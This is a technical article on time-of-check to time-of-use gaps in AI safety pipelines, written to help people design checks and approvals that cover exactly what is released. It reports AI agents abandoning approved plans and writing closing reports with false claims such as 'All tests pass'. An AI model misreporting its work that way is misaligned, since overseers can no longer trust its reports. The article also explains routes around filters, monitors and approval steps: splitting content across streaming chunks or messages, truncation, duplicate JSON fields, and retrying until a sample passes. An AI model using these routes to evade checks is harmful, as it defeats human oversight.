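# Time-of-check to time-of-use gaps in AI safety pipelines

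## What it takes for a check to cover what is used

A time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) gap exists when what a system uses differs from what it checked in a way that could have changed the verdict. The term comes from computer security, where researchers described the flaw in operating systems as early as the 1970s. AI safety pipelines, which put checks in front of what a language model writes or does, have the same weakness. For example, a filter reads a draft answer before the user sees it, a manager approves a payment before a software agent makes it, or a test team examines a model before the company deploys it. Each verdict applies only to what was checked at that moment, but what takes effect afterwards may be a different draft, a payment to a different account or a model with different settings.

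A check is any step that decides whether something may go ahead, whether a rule, a model or a person carries it out. Use is the moment when the thing takes effect, and the window is the time between the two. Research on such gaps in AI systems is young. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, presented the first study of them in agents built on language models, with a benchmark of 66 realistic tasks. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, sorted 39 papers by their main mechanism and placed only two under TOCTOU. Lilienthal and Hong consider an agent that validates something outside itself, such as a file or the reply of a web service, which then changes before the agent relies on it. This closely resembles the original Unix flaw, but with language models, things other than the outside world can also change.

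### A name is not the object

On Unix-family systems such as Linux and macOS, some programs run with the administrator's powers even when an ordinary user starts them. Such a program can write to any file on the machine, so before it saves data to a file that the user names, it must check that the user has permission to write to that file. Unix has had a function for this check, called access, since 1979. The program calls access on the file name and, if the user has permission, then calls open on the same name.

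*Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) describes what can happen between the access call and the open call. The user names a harmless file, /tmp/X, and access confirms that the user may write to it. Before the program calls open, the user deletes /tmp/X and creates a link with the same name to the system's password file. The open call follows the link, and the program writes to the password file with the administrator's powers. Both calls work as documented. Several versions of xterm, a widely used terminal program, had this flaw.

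The operating system looks up a path name afresh each time a program uses it, directory by directory, so anyone who can change one of those directories can change which file the name leads to. Unix programs can also refer to a file by its file descriptor, which they get when they open the file. The descriptor points directly to the file itself, and no other process can re-point it. Bishop and Dilger derive the rule that the flaw can occur when two calls both refer to a file by name, but not when they share a descriptor.

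The first classic fix is therefore to look the name up once and keep using the object it refers to, for example through a file descriptor. The descriptor fixes which file the program has but not the file's contents, which anyone with write permission can still change. It also does not fully solve the problem of access. As Dean and Hu (2004) point out in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, a user's right to a file depends on every directory along the path, and the descriptor does not carry that information.

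The second cure is to make check and use atomic, meaning one indivisible step. The Linux manual's *access(2)* page warns against the access-then-open pattern and describes a safer one, in which the program temporarily takes on the user's identity and calls open directly. The operating system then tests the user's permission as part of opening the file, so the program doesn't rely on an earlier result that could be out of date.

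It is tempting to think that a careful program could do without either cure by checking more often. Dean and Hu proved that it cannot, given three assumptions: every permission test goes by path name, no such test also hands back a fixed reference to the file, and the attacker can win every race. Let the program make any number of checks, mixed with other calls. The attacker puts the harmless file in place just before each check and the forbidden file just after it. Every check then meets the harmless file, every other call meets the forbidden one, and the program never finds an inconsistency it could react to. The argument does not depend on files. It applies wherever a system has no single step that both checks a thing and takes hold of it. (Against an attacker who loses some of the races, repeated checks can still help.)

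### Samples, calls, contexts and loops

Calling a language model again with the same prompt is not a reliable way to get back the text that was checked. A model produces text in small units called tokens. For each position it computes a probability distribution over possible tokens, and a sampling step picks one. The resulting output is called a sample, and a second call draws another, which may differ. Developers sometimes try to prevent such differences by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the sampler always pick the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI lab Thinking Machines, describes a test in which researchers sent one short prompt about Richard Feynman to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses agreed for the first 102 tokens; then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace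 as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The differences were caused by the load on the server. The number of requests it handles together affects the order in which it adds up rounded numbers, and tiny differences in the sums can change which token is picked. The lab could make all 1,000 answers identical only by replacing parts of the server's software. Some current models don't offer the temperature setting at all. In the *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic tells developers to omit it.

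Each model call is also separate from every other. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that OpenAI's coding agent Codex sends its model the whole conversation with each request because the requests are stateless, meaning the server does not rely on anything kept from the previous one. The same holds when the second call goes to a checker, a model that judges the first model's output. The checker receives only what the harness (the software that runs the model's tool calls and asks for approvals) puts into its request.

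A model's context is everything it reads in one call. In Codex this includes general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a message about permissions, the current folder, and the conversation so far with the results of earlier tool calls. Most of this can change between calls in the same conversation, so the model may read quite different things in each. For example, an outside tool server can change its list of tools, and once the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items meant to represent it. Anthropic's newest models return blocks of their reasoning, which the developer sends back with the next request. Each block is valid only with the system prompt, tools and messages that came before it, and by default the request fails if the developer has changed any of these. This safeguard ties a piece of reasoning, rather than a safety verdict, to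 its context.

An agent is a model that runs in a loop. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes how a web browser agent observes the current page, decides on an action, acts, and repeats until it reaches the goal. Codex runs the same loop with files and shell commands, and it may make hundreds of tool calls before returning control to the user. Every pass through the loop opens a window because the agent decides from an observation that is already a little old, and a check between deciding and acting makes that window longer.

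### Content, context and state

C is the checked item and U is the used item. Each is a triple of content, context and state. The content is the text or data itself, such as the words of an answer, the bytes of a file, or a tool call with all its arguments. The context is everything a model or program reads along with the content. The state is whatever the action depends on in the outside world, such as a price, a balance or a permission.

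C contains what the check relied on, including its assumptions. A spending rule that never looks up earlier payments in effect assumes there are none. If there are some, C and U differ before any time has passed.

An item is bad if using it would do the harm that the check exists to prevent. Whether it is bad depends on the whole triple. For example, paying a supplier 480 pounds may be fine at noon but bad at one o'clock if a colleague has paid the same invoice in the meantime. Two triples count as equal if they match in everything that affects whether the item is bad, so a new timestamp in a log file usually doesn't make them unequal.

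Now suppose that the pipeline releases U only after C has passed. Every bad release is then a case in which C passed and U is bad. If U equals C in such a case, C was bad too, and the checker made a mistake. If U does not equal C, the checker may have been perfectly right about C. Adding up the probabilities of these two kinds of case gives an upper bound:

P(U is released and bad) ≤ P(C is bad and passes) + P(C passes, U differs from C, and U is bad)

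This is a bound and not an equation, partly because a bad C that passes and then turns into a different bad U counts under both terms. A more accurate checker shrinks the first term, including this overlap, but not the rest of the second term. In those remaining cases C was good, and even a perfect checker passes every good C.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 1 in 100 proposed payments is bad and the checker passes a tenth of those, so the first term is 0.1 percent. Suppose also that in 0.5 percent of all cases a good payment passes and then turns bad before it goes out. The total is 0.6 percent. A checker that missed a tenth as many bad payments would lower the total only to 0.51 percent, while halving the second term would lower it to 0.35 percent. If the pipeline refused to release any U that differs from C, the second term would be zero, whatever the quality of the checker. Both Unix cures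 work this way, without improving the permission test.

The derivation assumed that nothing goes out before C has passed. If an action can start while the check is still running, or can reach the world by an unchecked route, the derivation needs another term for bad items released without a verdict. Rashidi reports a case from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When started in a new folder, the program asked whether the user trusted the project there. Versions before 1.0.111 could run the project's code before the user answered, so improving the dialog's wording would not have helped.

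That leaves four questions to ask of any step in a pipeline: whether the used item has the same content as the checked one, whether it has the same context, whether it has the same state, and whether the check finished before the item was used. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar requirement for access control. In its specification, the decision to allow an action is a function of explicit inputs: the complete action, the policies in force, the evidence, the context and the time. If one of them changes in a way that matters to the decision, the system has to refuse the action or decide again.

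### An invoice for 480 pounds

A small firm has an agent that pays suppliers. The firm allows it to spend at most 500 pounds a month and requires a person to approve each payment. The agent has spent nothing this month when a paper supplier sends an invoice for 480 pounds.

| Time | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Proposal | The model produces a tool call: pay 480 pounds to the supplier, account ending 3391 |
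| 10:01 | Automated check | A rule compares the month's spending with the limit, and a second model compares the payment with the invoice |
| 14:30 | Human approval | A bookkeeper reads a summary and clicks "approve" |
| 14:31 | Payment page | The agent fills in the bank's web form and presses the button |
| 14:32 | Ledger entry | The agent records 480 pounds as spent |

The pipeline settles what C will be at 10:00, before there is a verdict that could go stale. Wu and colleagues trace how a request becomes a goal, then a plan, then one or more tool calls, and finally an operation with concrete values, which may differ materially from the request. Suppose the check examines the plan, "pay the paper supplier's invoice", and the model writes the tool call only afterwards. The tool call is a new sample, and its account number has passed no check because the plan did not contain one. The check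 should examine the finished tool call, with the payee, account, amount and currency filled in.

If the harness hands exactly that tool call to the checker at 10:01, the content is the same, but the context may well differ. Suppose the account number came from an email at 09:40, in which someone writing as the supplier announced new bank details, and the invoice shows no account number. A checker that receives only the invoice and the tool call will find that they agree. If it also received the email, it might notice that the bank details changed twenty minutes before the model proposed the payment. As for state, the rule used a monthly spending total of zero, which was correct at 10:01. The answer to the fourth question depends on the harness. Some designs save time by running a slow check in parallel with the action, so a bank transfer could go out before the check finishes, and it would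 be hard to reverse.

The approval at 14:30 adds a person and therefore a long wait. The bookkeeper sees a summary while a stored tool call waits to run. In *Loopjacking*, Kumar (2026) uses the title word for cases where a human approves what they understand as one operation and the system applies the approval to a materially different one. Either the summary was misleading from the start, or it was accurate and the stored operation changed after the click. Kumar reproduced the second kind in released versions of two agent products. An approval that does not name the exact action does not prevent this. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested such approvals against four attacks: altering the arguments, reusing an old approval, extending an approval to a new recipient, and swapping the file behind a link. All four succeeded every time.

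The approval is also part of the state. In an example from *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), an agent is about to update a support ticket when a newer decision supersedes the approval it holds. The ticket is still at version 7, so a test for changes to the ticket passes. Similarly, if the bookkeeper withdrew approval at half past two, the invoice would be unchanged, but the permission to pay it would be gone.

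The agent next has to use the bank's web page. Irshad and colleagues describe a common design for browser agents in which the software reduces a page to a numbered list of elements and the model replies with the number of the element to press, such as 7. Like a Unix file name, that number can refer to something else by the time it is used. If the page redraws between the observation and the click, element 7 may be a different button. The button's label is also only a name, since the page's author can choose any label. What the click does depends on the values in the form and the address to which the form sends them. In the invoice case, the payment can go wrong without an attacker. If the bank adds a 25-pound fee for same-day transfers on the last screen, the firm pays 505 pounds, which is over the limit, because both checks were made on the original 480.

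The ledger entry shows the weakness of the spending rule. A colleague's agent that draws on the same monthly limit could have paid 100 pounds for printer repairs at noon. The first agent's check would have been correct at 10:01, and the second agent's check would have been correct at noon if the ledger still showed zero, but together they would have spent 580 pounds. *ADF-EA* (2026), a design for agents that control devices, makes the general point that authorization is relative to captured state, so later changes call for a new validation or for protection on the provider's side. For the ledger, this protection would be a commit guard, a condition that the ledger tests in the same step in which it records the spending. The guard would have to run before the money leaves, because a refusal at 14:32 would leave the payment unrecorded without preventing it.

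### Accident and attack

The bank's fee and the printer repair are accidents whose timing nobody chose, so the risk from such changes depends on the length of the window. Suppose that other payments large enough to break the limit (anything above 20 pounds) reach the ledger about once per eight-hour working day, at random times. The chance that at least one arrives within a window of w hours is 1 − e^(−w/8). Between the automated check at 10:01 and the payment at 14:31, it is about 43 percent. If the harness reads the ledger again at 14:30, the chance falls to about 0.2 percent, so a late second check removes most of the risk from accidents with little effort.

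The sender of the email with new bank details, by contrast, chose what to change and when, so a rate measured in ordinary operation doesn't predict their chance of success. Bishop and Dilger separate two conditions that must both hold before anyone can exploit the flaw. The program must leave an interval between check and use, and someone untrusted must be able to invalidate the program's assumptions during that interval. For a file name, they show that the second condition holds if an untrusted user can alter any component of the path. Designers can examine a pipeline the same way by listing everything that U depends on and who can write to each item, which may be the most useful hour they spend on it. For the invoice, the supplier (or anyone posing as the supplier) can write to the email and the invoice. The bank controls the payment page, and colleagues and their agents write to the ledger.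 No one should be able to write to the stored tool call, but often someone can.

The window in the original Unix flaw is surprisingly hard to hit on purpose. On a 500-megahertz machine, with the timing tuned by hand, Dean and Hu succeeded 14 times in a million attempts. On a slower machine from the early 1990s, the attack succeeded 1,316 times in a million. Their likely explanation is that processors have become much faster over the decades, while the time slice a program gets before another one takes over has hardly changed, so access and open now usually run within one slice. Even so, the million attempts on the 500-megahertz machine took about 13 hours, which is roughly one success per hour, and an attacker needs only one.

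AI pipelines mostly lack even this protection. The window in the Unix case lasts a tiny fraction of a second, while the window in the invoice case lasts four and a half hours because it has to allow for a bookkeeper who has other work. An attacker who can write to something U depends on doesn't have to win a race and can make the change at any point in those hours. A web page can even react to the agent's visit, showing one thing when the agent looks and another when it clicks. Moving the last check closer to the payment worked well against accidents but does little against such a page. The harness has to compare what is about to run with what passed the check, and stop if they differ.

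## Releasing the output that was checked, not a new sample

Releasing the checked output is simple for written answers, because a finished text doesn't change until something rewrites it. The pipeline only has to save the text that passed the check and send it. It fails if it calls the model again after the check and sends the new answer, because the verdict applies only to the earlier one.

### How a second sample gets in

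The simplest way to create this gap is to join two functions that each generate their own answer. One passes its answer to the checker and returns only yes or no. The other, perhaps older, streams its answer to the user. The combined pipeline then checks one sample and releases another. The error doesn't show in the log, which records a pass before every release. A model call that polishes, shortens or translates a draft after the check has the same effect, because its output is also a new sample.

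The gap is harder to spot when a retry causes it. Suppose an answer passes its check just before the connection times out. The retry code resends the request, and the model writes a new answer. The harness finds a pass recorded under the request's ID, so it releases the new answer without checking it. The mistake was recording the pass under the request instead of under the text that was checked.

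A pause for human approval can also cause a program to release a new sample instead of the one that was checked. LangChain's *Interrupts*, a documentation page for the agent framework LangGraph, describes how a program can stop and wait for a person. LangGraph divides a program into steps called nodes, and once the person has answered, the paused node starts again from its first line. If that node requests a draft from the model and then asks the person to approve it, it requests another draft when it resumes. It does not ask the person again, because the approval step returns the answer already given. The program then sends the second draft, which nobody has read, although the person approved only the first. A respondent in the LangChain forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume* explained that the restart is intentional and that a node has no supported way to detect that it is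 resuming. LangChain's own example of text review avoids the problem because its node reads text that is already in the saved state.

An agent's plan and the actions that follow it are also separate samples. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, measured how well the two agree. Three models each wrote a plan for a task and then worked through the task step by step, with the plan in their context but nothing to enforce it. A rule-based program checked whether the actions included the planned steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. The agents kept to the plan in 12 to 45 percent of runs on three of the four benchmarks, depending on the model and the benchmark, and in 42 to 68 percent on the fourth. The agents kept to long plans less often. In one set of web tasks, DeepSeek-V4 kept to 39 percent of its plans with four or five steps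 and 6 percent of those with more than ten.

Agents also depart from their plans in real use. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared plans with actions in 2,646 coding sessions and found that agents abandoned 27.7 percent of their stated steps on average. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, counts 763 cases (11.5 percent) in which the agent left the expected course, such as a plan it had set with the user. Leaving a plan isn't always a fault. An agent that opens a file and finds a planned step unnecessary should probably skip it, and in the coding sessions, the size of the departure did not predict whether the developer later had to change the agent's code. But this means that approving a plan approves at most what the agent intends to do, and the code it then writes needs its own check.

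The last route is to check a summary because the full text is long. A model-written summary is another sample, and it may leave out almost everything. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that an agent's closing report mentioned about one in eleven of its actions. Some reports also made claims unsupported by the log, such as "All tests pass" when the agent had never run a test. The more the actions had departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan. A reviewer who compares the report with the approved plan is therefore likely to find that they match in the sessions where the agent did something else.

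### What a pass is worth for the next sample

To see how much protection a pipeline loses if it releases a new sample after the checked output passes, suppose that 10 percent of prompts are risky. These prompts yield a bad output 20 percent of the time, and the rest never do. The checker catches 90 percent of bad outputs and wrongly blocks 5 percent of good ones. Without a check, 2 percent of outputs are bad.

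In a hypothetical run of 100,000 prompts, a model produces 2,000 bad outputs and 98,000 good ones. The check passes 200 of the bad outputs and 93,100 of the good ones. If the pipeline releases the outputs that it checked, 200 of the 93,300 released outputs are bad, or about 0.21 percent.

If the pipeline draws a new sample after each pass, the rate of bad releases depends on which prompts passed. The 10,000 risky prompts produce 8,000 good outputs, of which 7,600 pass, and 2,000 bad ones, of which 200 pass. So 7,800 of the 93,300 passes come from risky prompts, and the new samples for these prompts are bad 20 percent of the time. That makes 1,560 bad releases, or about 1.67 percent. The check now removes about a sixth of the bad outputs instead of nearly nine tenths. A better checker would barely help, since even one that never missed a bad output would leave the rate at 1.63 percent.

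The check still does some good because a pass is evidence about the prompt. Risky prompts fail more often, so they make up 10 percent of all prompts but only 8.4 percent of those that pass. In general, let p be a prompt's own rate of bad outputs, with average m across prompts, and let the checker pass a share g of good outputs and a share t of bad ones. The bad share among fresh samples is then

m − (g − t) × Var(p) / P(pass)

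where Var(p), the variance, measures how much prompts differ in their rate. If they don't differ at all, a pass carries no information about the next sample. The table keeps the overall rate at 2 percent and the same checker, and changes only how the bad outputs are spread over prompts.

| Which prompts yield bad outputs | Bad share, checked output released | Bad share, fresh sample released |
|---|---|---|
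| 2% of prompts, every time | 0.21% | 0.21% |
| 4% of prompts, half the time | 0.21% | 1.13% |
| 10% of prompts, 20% of the time | 0.21% | 1.67% |
| All prompts, 2% of the time | 0.21% | 2.00% |

In the first row, the prompt determines the verdict, so a pass on one sample is enough to release another. A pipeline that relies on this might as well check the prompt directly. Refusals come fairly close to this case when the model always picks the most likely token. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes a simple readout of a model's internal activity at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts its answer. In seven models, the readout almost perfectly separated the prompts the model would refuse from the rest. Agents' actions are probably nearer the bottom of the table, because agents follow even their own plans loosely.

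Checking more samples gives more evidence about the prompt, but in the worked case, twelve in a row would have to pass before an unchecked thirteenth was as safe as a single checked output. This assumes that the checker's errors are independent. Researchers in AI control, who plan for models that may be working against their overseers, sometimes resample to gather evidence about an output or to replace it. A replacement needs its own check there too.

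### Retrying until something passes

A pipeline that checks every new sample and releases only the one that passed has no gap between check and use. But if it keeps sampling until one passes, it can still release far more bad outputs than the checker's error rate suggests.

If a prompt yields a bad output 90 percent of the time and the checker is the same as before, one try has a 9 percent chance of releasing a bad output (0.9 × 0.1) and a 9.5 percent chance of releasing a good one (0.1 × 0.95). The checker blocks the output in the other 81.5 percent of cases. With unlimited retries, an output eventually passes, and the chance that it is bad is 9 / (9 + 9.5), or about 49 percent. The chance of releasing a bad output rises from 9 to 49 percent because the checker, which still misses one in ten bad outputs, gets many chances to miss one.

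Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a general formula that covers this case. If each try passes with probability s, and is both correct and passes with probability a, then N tries deliver a correct output with probability (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N). More tries bring this probability closer to a/s but never above it. The probability of delivering an incorrect output rises in the same way towards 1 − a/s.

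For a single prompt with a known rate, this gives no reason to stop at any particular number of tries, because the outputs released on each try have the same mixture of good and bad. Caps make sense because the kind of prompt is unknown, and each block makes a bad one more likely. Suppose that 1 percent of prompts are of the 90-percent kind and the other 99 percent are harmless. After one block, the chance that the prompt is bad rises from 1 to 14 percent. After two blocks it is 73 percent, and after three it is 98 percent, so almost all the prompts still being retried are bad.

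| Tries allowed | Chance that a 90-percent prompt ends in a bad release | Good releases per bad release on the last try, all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0% | 1,046 |
| 2 | 16.3% | 65 |
| 3 | 22.3% | 5 |
| 4 | 27.2% | 1.3 |
| No limit | 48.6% | falls to 1.06 |

The last column can be used to set the cap by comparing the harm of a bad release with the benefit of a good answer. If one bad release does as much harm as ten good answers do good, the pipeline should allow a second try but not a third. If it does as much harm as a hundred good answers do good, the pipeline should not retry at all.

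Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming tasks. They drew 200 solutions per task from each model, accepted the first that passed a limited set of tests, and used a larger set to judge whether it was correct. The share of wrong solutions among those accepted grew with the number of tries, even though the draws were independent, because the models solved the easy tasks within a few tries and the hard ones remained. When the harm of a wrong solution was set at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best cap was five tries or fewer for all four models, even with free computing. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero. The share of wrong solutions rose steeply for some models and gradually for others, and the researchers could not explain why, so a team has to measure how fast it rises in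 its own system.

The table optimistically assumes that when the checker wrongly blocks a harmless prompt, the next try has an independent chance of passing. A checker that wrongly blocks one answer about a topic may well block every answer about it, so the second try would rescue fewer good answers than the 65 to 1 ratio suggests. Wrong approvals recur too. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems got past at least six of eight model judges. Passing the checker's objections back to the model makes this worse, because the model then writes later drafts to pass the checker, and the miss rate measured on first drafts no longer applies.

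A reasonable default is therefore one retry, or none where a bad release is expensive, followed by a refusal or a referral to a person. The cap should count blocks per task and not per call. Otherwise an outer loop that restarts the whole request resets the counter, and so does a user who presses "regenerate". (Running the checker several times on the same output is a different operation, as *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) also stresses, and does not produce new candidates.)

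### Why temperature zero does not make the second call identical

Calling the model again after the check can release an unchecked output, even at temperature zero. In the test with the Feynman prompt, 1,000 calls produced 80 different answers, and the most common came up only 78 times, so a second call would have matched the first less than 8 percent of the time.

Server load matters because it can change the order in which rounded numbers are added, and the order affects the result. In an example from Thinking Machines, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. Doing the subtraction first gives 0.1.

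Thinking Machines shows that when a model generates text, the order of the additions changes with the size of the batch, the group of requests that the server processes together. The fastest way to split up a long sum depends on that size. Many people had blamed the graphics chip, whose thousands of parallel calculations might finish in a different order each time, but the same matrix multiplication on the same chip gave exactly the same result 1,000 times. Most of the differences caused by batch size have no effect on the output. They can change which token is chosen only when two tokens are almost equally likely, and every later token then depends on the changed text.

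The lab fixed this by rewriting three basic operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This makes the server slower. Generating 1,000 short answers with a small model on one chip took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after some tuning. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead at about 34 percent for a later version, which the developers of the serving software SGLang built from the same operations.

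Other papers report larger slowdowns in unfavorable cases. *CoRun* (2026) reports that matrix multiplication with a fixed order can take up to 36 times as long as the standard version. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed reproducible output forced its whole batch onto the slower software and cut the batch's speed by 56 percent. Both papers propose faster methods. *LLM-42* lets the server generate quickly, then verifies the tokens with a fixed procedure and rolls back those that don't match. *CoRun* pads batches to a constant shape, because most standard operations give a request the same result anywhere in a batch of the same shape. *BlockLock* (2026) also keeps the standard software and fixes the batch shape, but does not guarantee the same output across different batch sizes. *Vosti* (2026) formally verifies that the serving software is deterministic, under stated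 assumptions. It also notes that production software, including SGLang and the similar program vLLM, now offers reproducible modes.

A team that runs its own servers can thus get reproducible output if it accepts some loss of speed. But reproducing the output is a poor way to close the gap between check and release, because both calls need the same prompt, model, software version and type of chip, and a customer of a hosted model usually controls only the prompt. Storing the checked text takes a few kilobytes and works with any model. Reproducibility is more useful to an investigator who wants to recreate an output months later.

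### How often refusals flip

Most of the evidence on how often a second sample differs in ways that matter for safety comes from studies of refusals. Researchers send a model the same harmful request repeatedly and record whether it refuses each time.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each across four temperatures. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, the label changed between tries for 18 to 28 percent of the requests. With the temperature fixed and five tries per request, it changed for 5 to 12 percent at temperature zero and 13 to 24 percent at temperature one. Some of this variation depends on how refusal is defined. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share of requests whose label changed over all 20 tries fell from 25 to 11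 percent. Some of it also comes from the judge, which sometimes gave identical texts different labels.

The effect of batching alone is much smaller. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, kept the temperature at zero and changed only how the server grouped requests. Automatic scoring of three small models suggested that 0.51 percent of the safety labels changed. Kadadekar read 63 of these changes and judged only 17 genuine. Most of the others were reworded refusals that the scoring had misread. Kadadekar estimated the true rate at about 0.16 percent. Across 15 models, the rate ranged from zero to 2.4 percent, and changes from compliance to refusal were about twice as common as the reverse. The standard software reproduced 22 changes on 55 cases chosen because their labels had changed before, and the batch-independent version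 produced none.

Part of the gap between these numbers comes from how they were measured. Larsen checks whether any of several tries differs, using three labels and an automatic judge. Kadadekar compares matched runs and corrects the result by hand. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) falls between the two. It reports that only 12 to 58 percent of responses at temperature zero were identical from one run to the next, but just 1 to 4.3 percent of the refusal verdicts changed. The wording changes far more often than the decision, which may be why a pipeline can release the wrong sample for a long time before anyone notices.

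A model's decision whether to refuse becomes less stable at higher temperatures. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, drew 100 samples per prompt and found unsafe or otherwise failing responses in 5.5 percent of cases at temperature zero and 7.6 percent at temperature one. These averages include prompts that fail every time as well as prompts that fail occasionally. The first few words seem to matter most. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* reports that when one model always chose the likeliest token, 87 of its 91 refusals of harmful prompts began with the same few words. At temperature two, a very high setting, 43 percent of the samples for refused prompts departed from that opening within four tokens, and about half of those no longer began like any known refusal. The paper proposes generating the opening without randomness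 and, if it is a refusal, returning that same opening, which is the same principle as releasing the checked copy, applied to a few tokens.

Flips are also concentrated in certain prompts. In Larsen's study of a Llama model, 89 percent of the requests involving copyrighted text got unstable answers, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm did. Across all four models, 454 of 3,504 model-request pairs (13 percent) produced full help at least once, typically after about two attempts. Bad outputs are therefore more concentrated than in the worked case above, so a pass would be somewhat better evidence about the next sample. But a person who asks again will often get through, which is another reason to count blocks per user.

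The studies that name their models all used small or older ones, mostly with 1 to 12 billion parameters, so their rates can't be assumed to apply to current frontier models. They also repeated the same request in the same context. In a working pipeline, the context for a second call often includes a longer conversation or a new tool result, so its output may differ more from the first.

### Keeping the checked copy

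The remedy is to generate the output once and keep it unchanged from then on. This relies on a digest, a short value computed from data that in practice changes whenever the data change.

1. The harness puts the output into its final form, stores the exact bytes and computes their digest. Nothing except the harness can write to the store.
2. The checker receives the stored bytes, and the harness records the verdict together with the digest.
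3. The release step takes a digest as its input, not a prompt. It fetches the stored bytes, computes their digest again and looks for a pass recorded under that digest.
4. If it finds one, it sends those bytes. If not, it sends nothing and reports an error.

This makes the pass valid only for the exact bytes that were checked. The release step should be unable to call the model, so that a later code change can't reintroduce regeneration unnoticed. Comparing digests without keeping the copy would be safe, but the regenerated text would usually differ, so the pipeline would block nearly everything.

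Each of the routes described earlier has its own fix. After a timeout, the retry code looks for a stored output under the request's number and generates a new one only if none exists. In LangGraph, the model call goes in its own node before the approval node, so that a restart reads the saved draft. Formatting, translation and shortening happen before the check, or their result is checked separately. Edits by people need the same treatment. LangChain's example of an email tool lets the reviewer replace the recipient, subject and body during approval. The reviewer knows what will be sent, but an automated filter that ran earlier checked only the old version. For code written from an approved plan, the pipeline stores the code itself. The checker receives a long text in full, in overlapping pieces if necessary, and the summary is only a guide for human readers.

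The main drawback is delay, because users see nothing until the model has finished and the check is done, instead of seeing words appear right away. Checking long texts in full also takes more work than checking summaries. The storage and digests cost very little, but the store holds private and sometimes harmful text, including blocked drafts, so it needs access controls and a deletion date.

Developers can test for this fault by replacing the model with a stub, a program that returns "answer 1" on the first call, "answer 2" on the second, and so on. If the checker passes only "answer 1", the user must receive "answer 1" or nothing. Developers should then repeat the test with a timeout just after the check, a crash and restart, an approval that arrives an hour later, and every formatting step switched on. Another run should change one byte of the stored text between check and release, and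 the release must fail. In production, the harness can log the digest at the check and again when sending, and raise an alarm at the first release without a matching pass.

The stub has to return different text on every call. Software tests commonly use a stub that always returns the same text, but with that stub, a pipeline that regenerates its output after the check passes every test. The fault can also go unnoticed with a real model at temperature zero on a test server with no other traffic, because the batch size stays constant and the second call returns exactly the same text as the first. The two texts begin to differ only when requests from real users make the batch size vary.

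## Deciding what a separate checker sees and when it runs

Keeping the checked copy ensures that the pipeline releases the bytes it stored, but the checker may not have read all of those bytes, interpreted them as the recipient will, or finished before they took effect. That depends on what developers put into the checker's request and when they send it. Several widely used products favor speed over protection by default.

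### Partial, isolated and re-parsed copies

If a checker accepts 8,000 tokens and the harness silently cuts a 12,000-token report to fit, a pass covers only the first two thirds of the report. Anyone who can influence the report, such as the author of a web page that the agent summarizes, can try to place content in the unchecked last third. The log will still show a pass for the whole report unless the harness also records how much the checker read.

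Checking a long text in overlapping pieces helps only if the harmful part fits inside one piece. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding checks to language-model applications, can check an answer while the model is still writing it. According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, the default chunk is 200 tokens, and each check also rereads the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk. The first check reads tokens 1 to 200, and the second reads tokens 151 to 400. If an answer names a chemical at token 100 and gives the quantity at token 380, neither check reads both.

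Alternatively, the checker can read the whole answer so far at each check. For a 1,000-token answer in five chunks, it then reads 3,000 tokens in total instead of 1,200. For a 10,000-token answer, it reads 255,000 instead of 12,450, because rereading makes the total grow with the square of the length.

A complete message can also mislead a checker that doesn't see the conversation around it. Microsoft's *Content filtering* (October 2024 version) describes the filter for OpenAI's models on the Azure cloud service. In a prompt, the filter checks only the latest user message for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Suppose a user spreads a harmful question over three messages and then writes "now answer the combined question". Each message may pass when it arrives, but only the model reads all four together. The filter also checks the model's answer, so it may still catch the harmful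 content there.

Agents in the middle of a chain can also go unchecked. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that in the Agents SDK, its toolkit for building agents, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks run only for the agent that produces the final output. If a reception agent hands an invoice to a payment agent, and a third agent then writes to the supplier, neither kind of check covers the payment agent.

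Finally, the checker and the tool may receive identical bytes but parse them differently. Tool calls usually travel as JSON, a text format with named fields. Suppose a call contains the field "amount" twice, first as 48 and then as 480. The JSON standard doesn't specify which value to use, and programs differ. The checker may approve 48 pounds while the payment software sends 480. Comparing digests would not reveal this, because the bytes are the same. The harness should parse the call once, reject duplicate fields, and give the same parsed values to the checker and the tool.

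Microsoft's filter also depends on parsing. It can check a document inside the prompt for hidden instructions only if the developer puts tags around the document and escapes its special characters. Without the escaping, a document that contained the closing tag could presumably end the tagged area early and leave the rest unchecked.

### System-call wrappers and the second read

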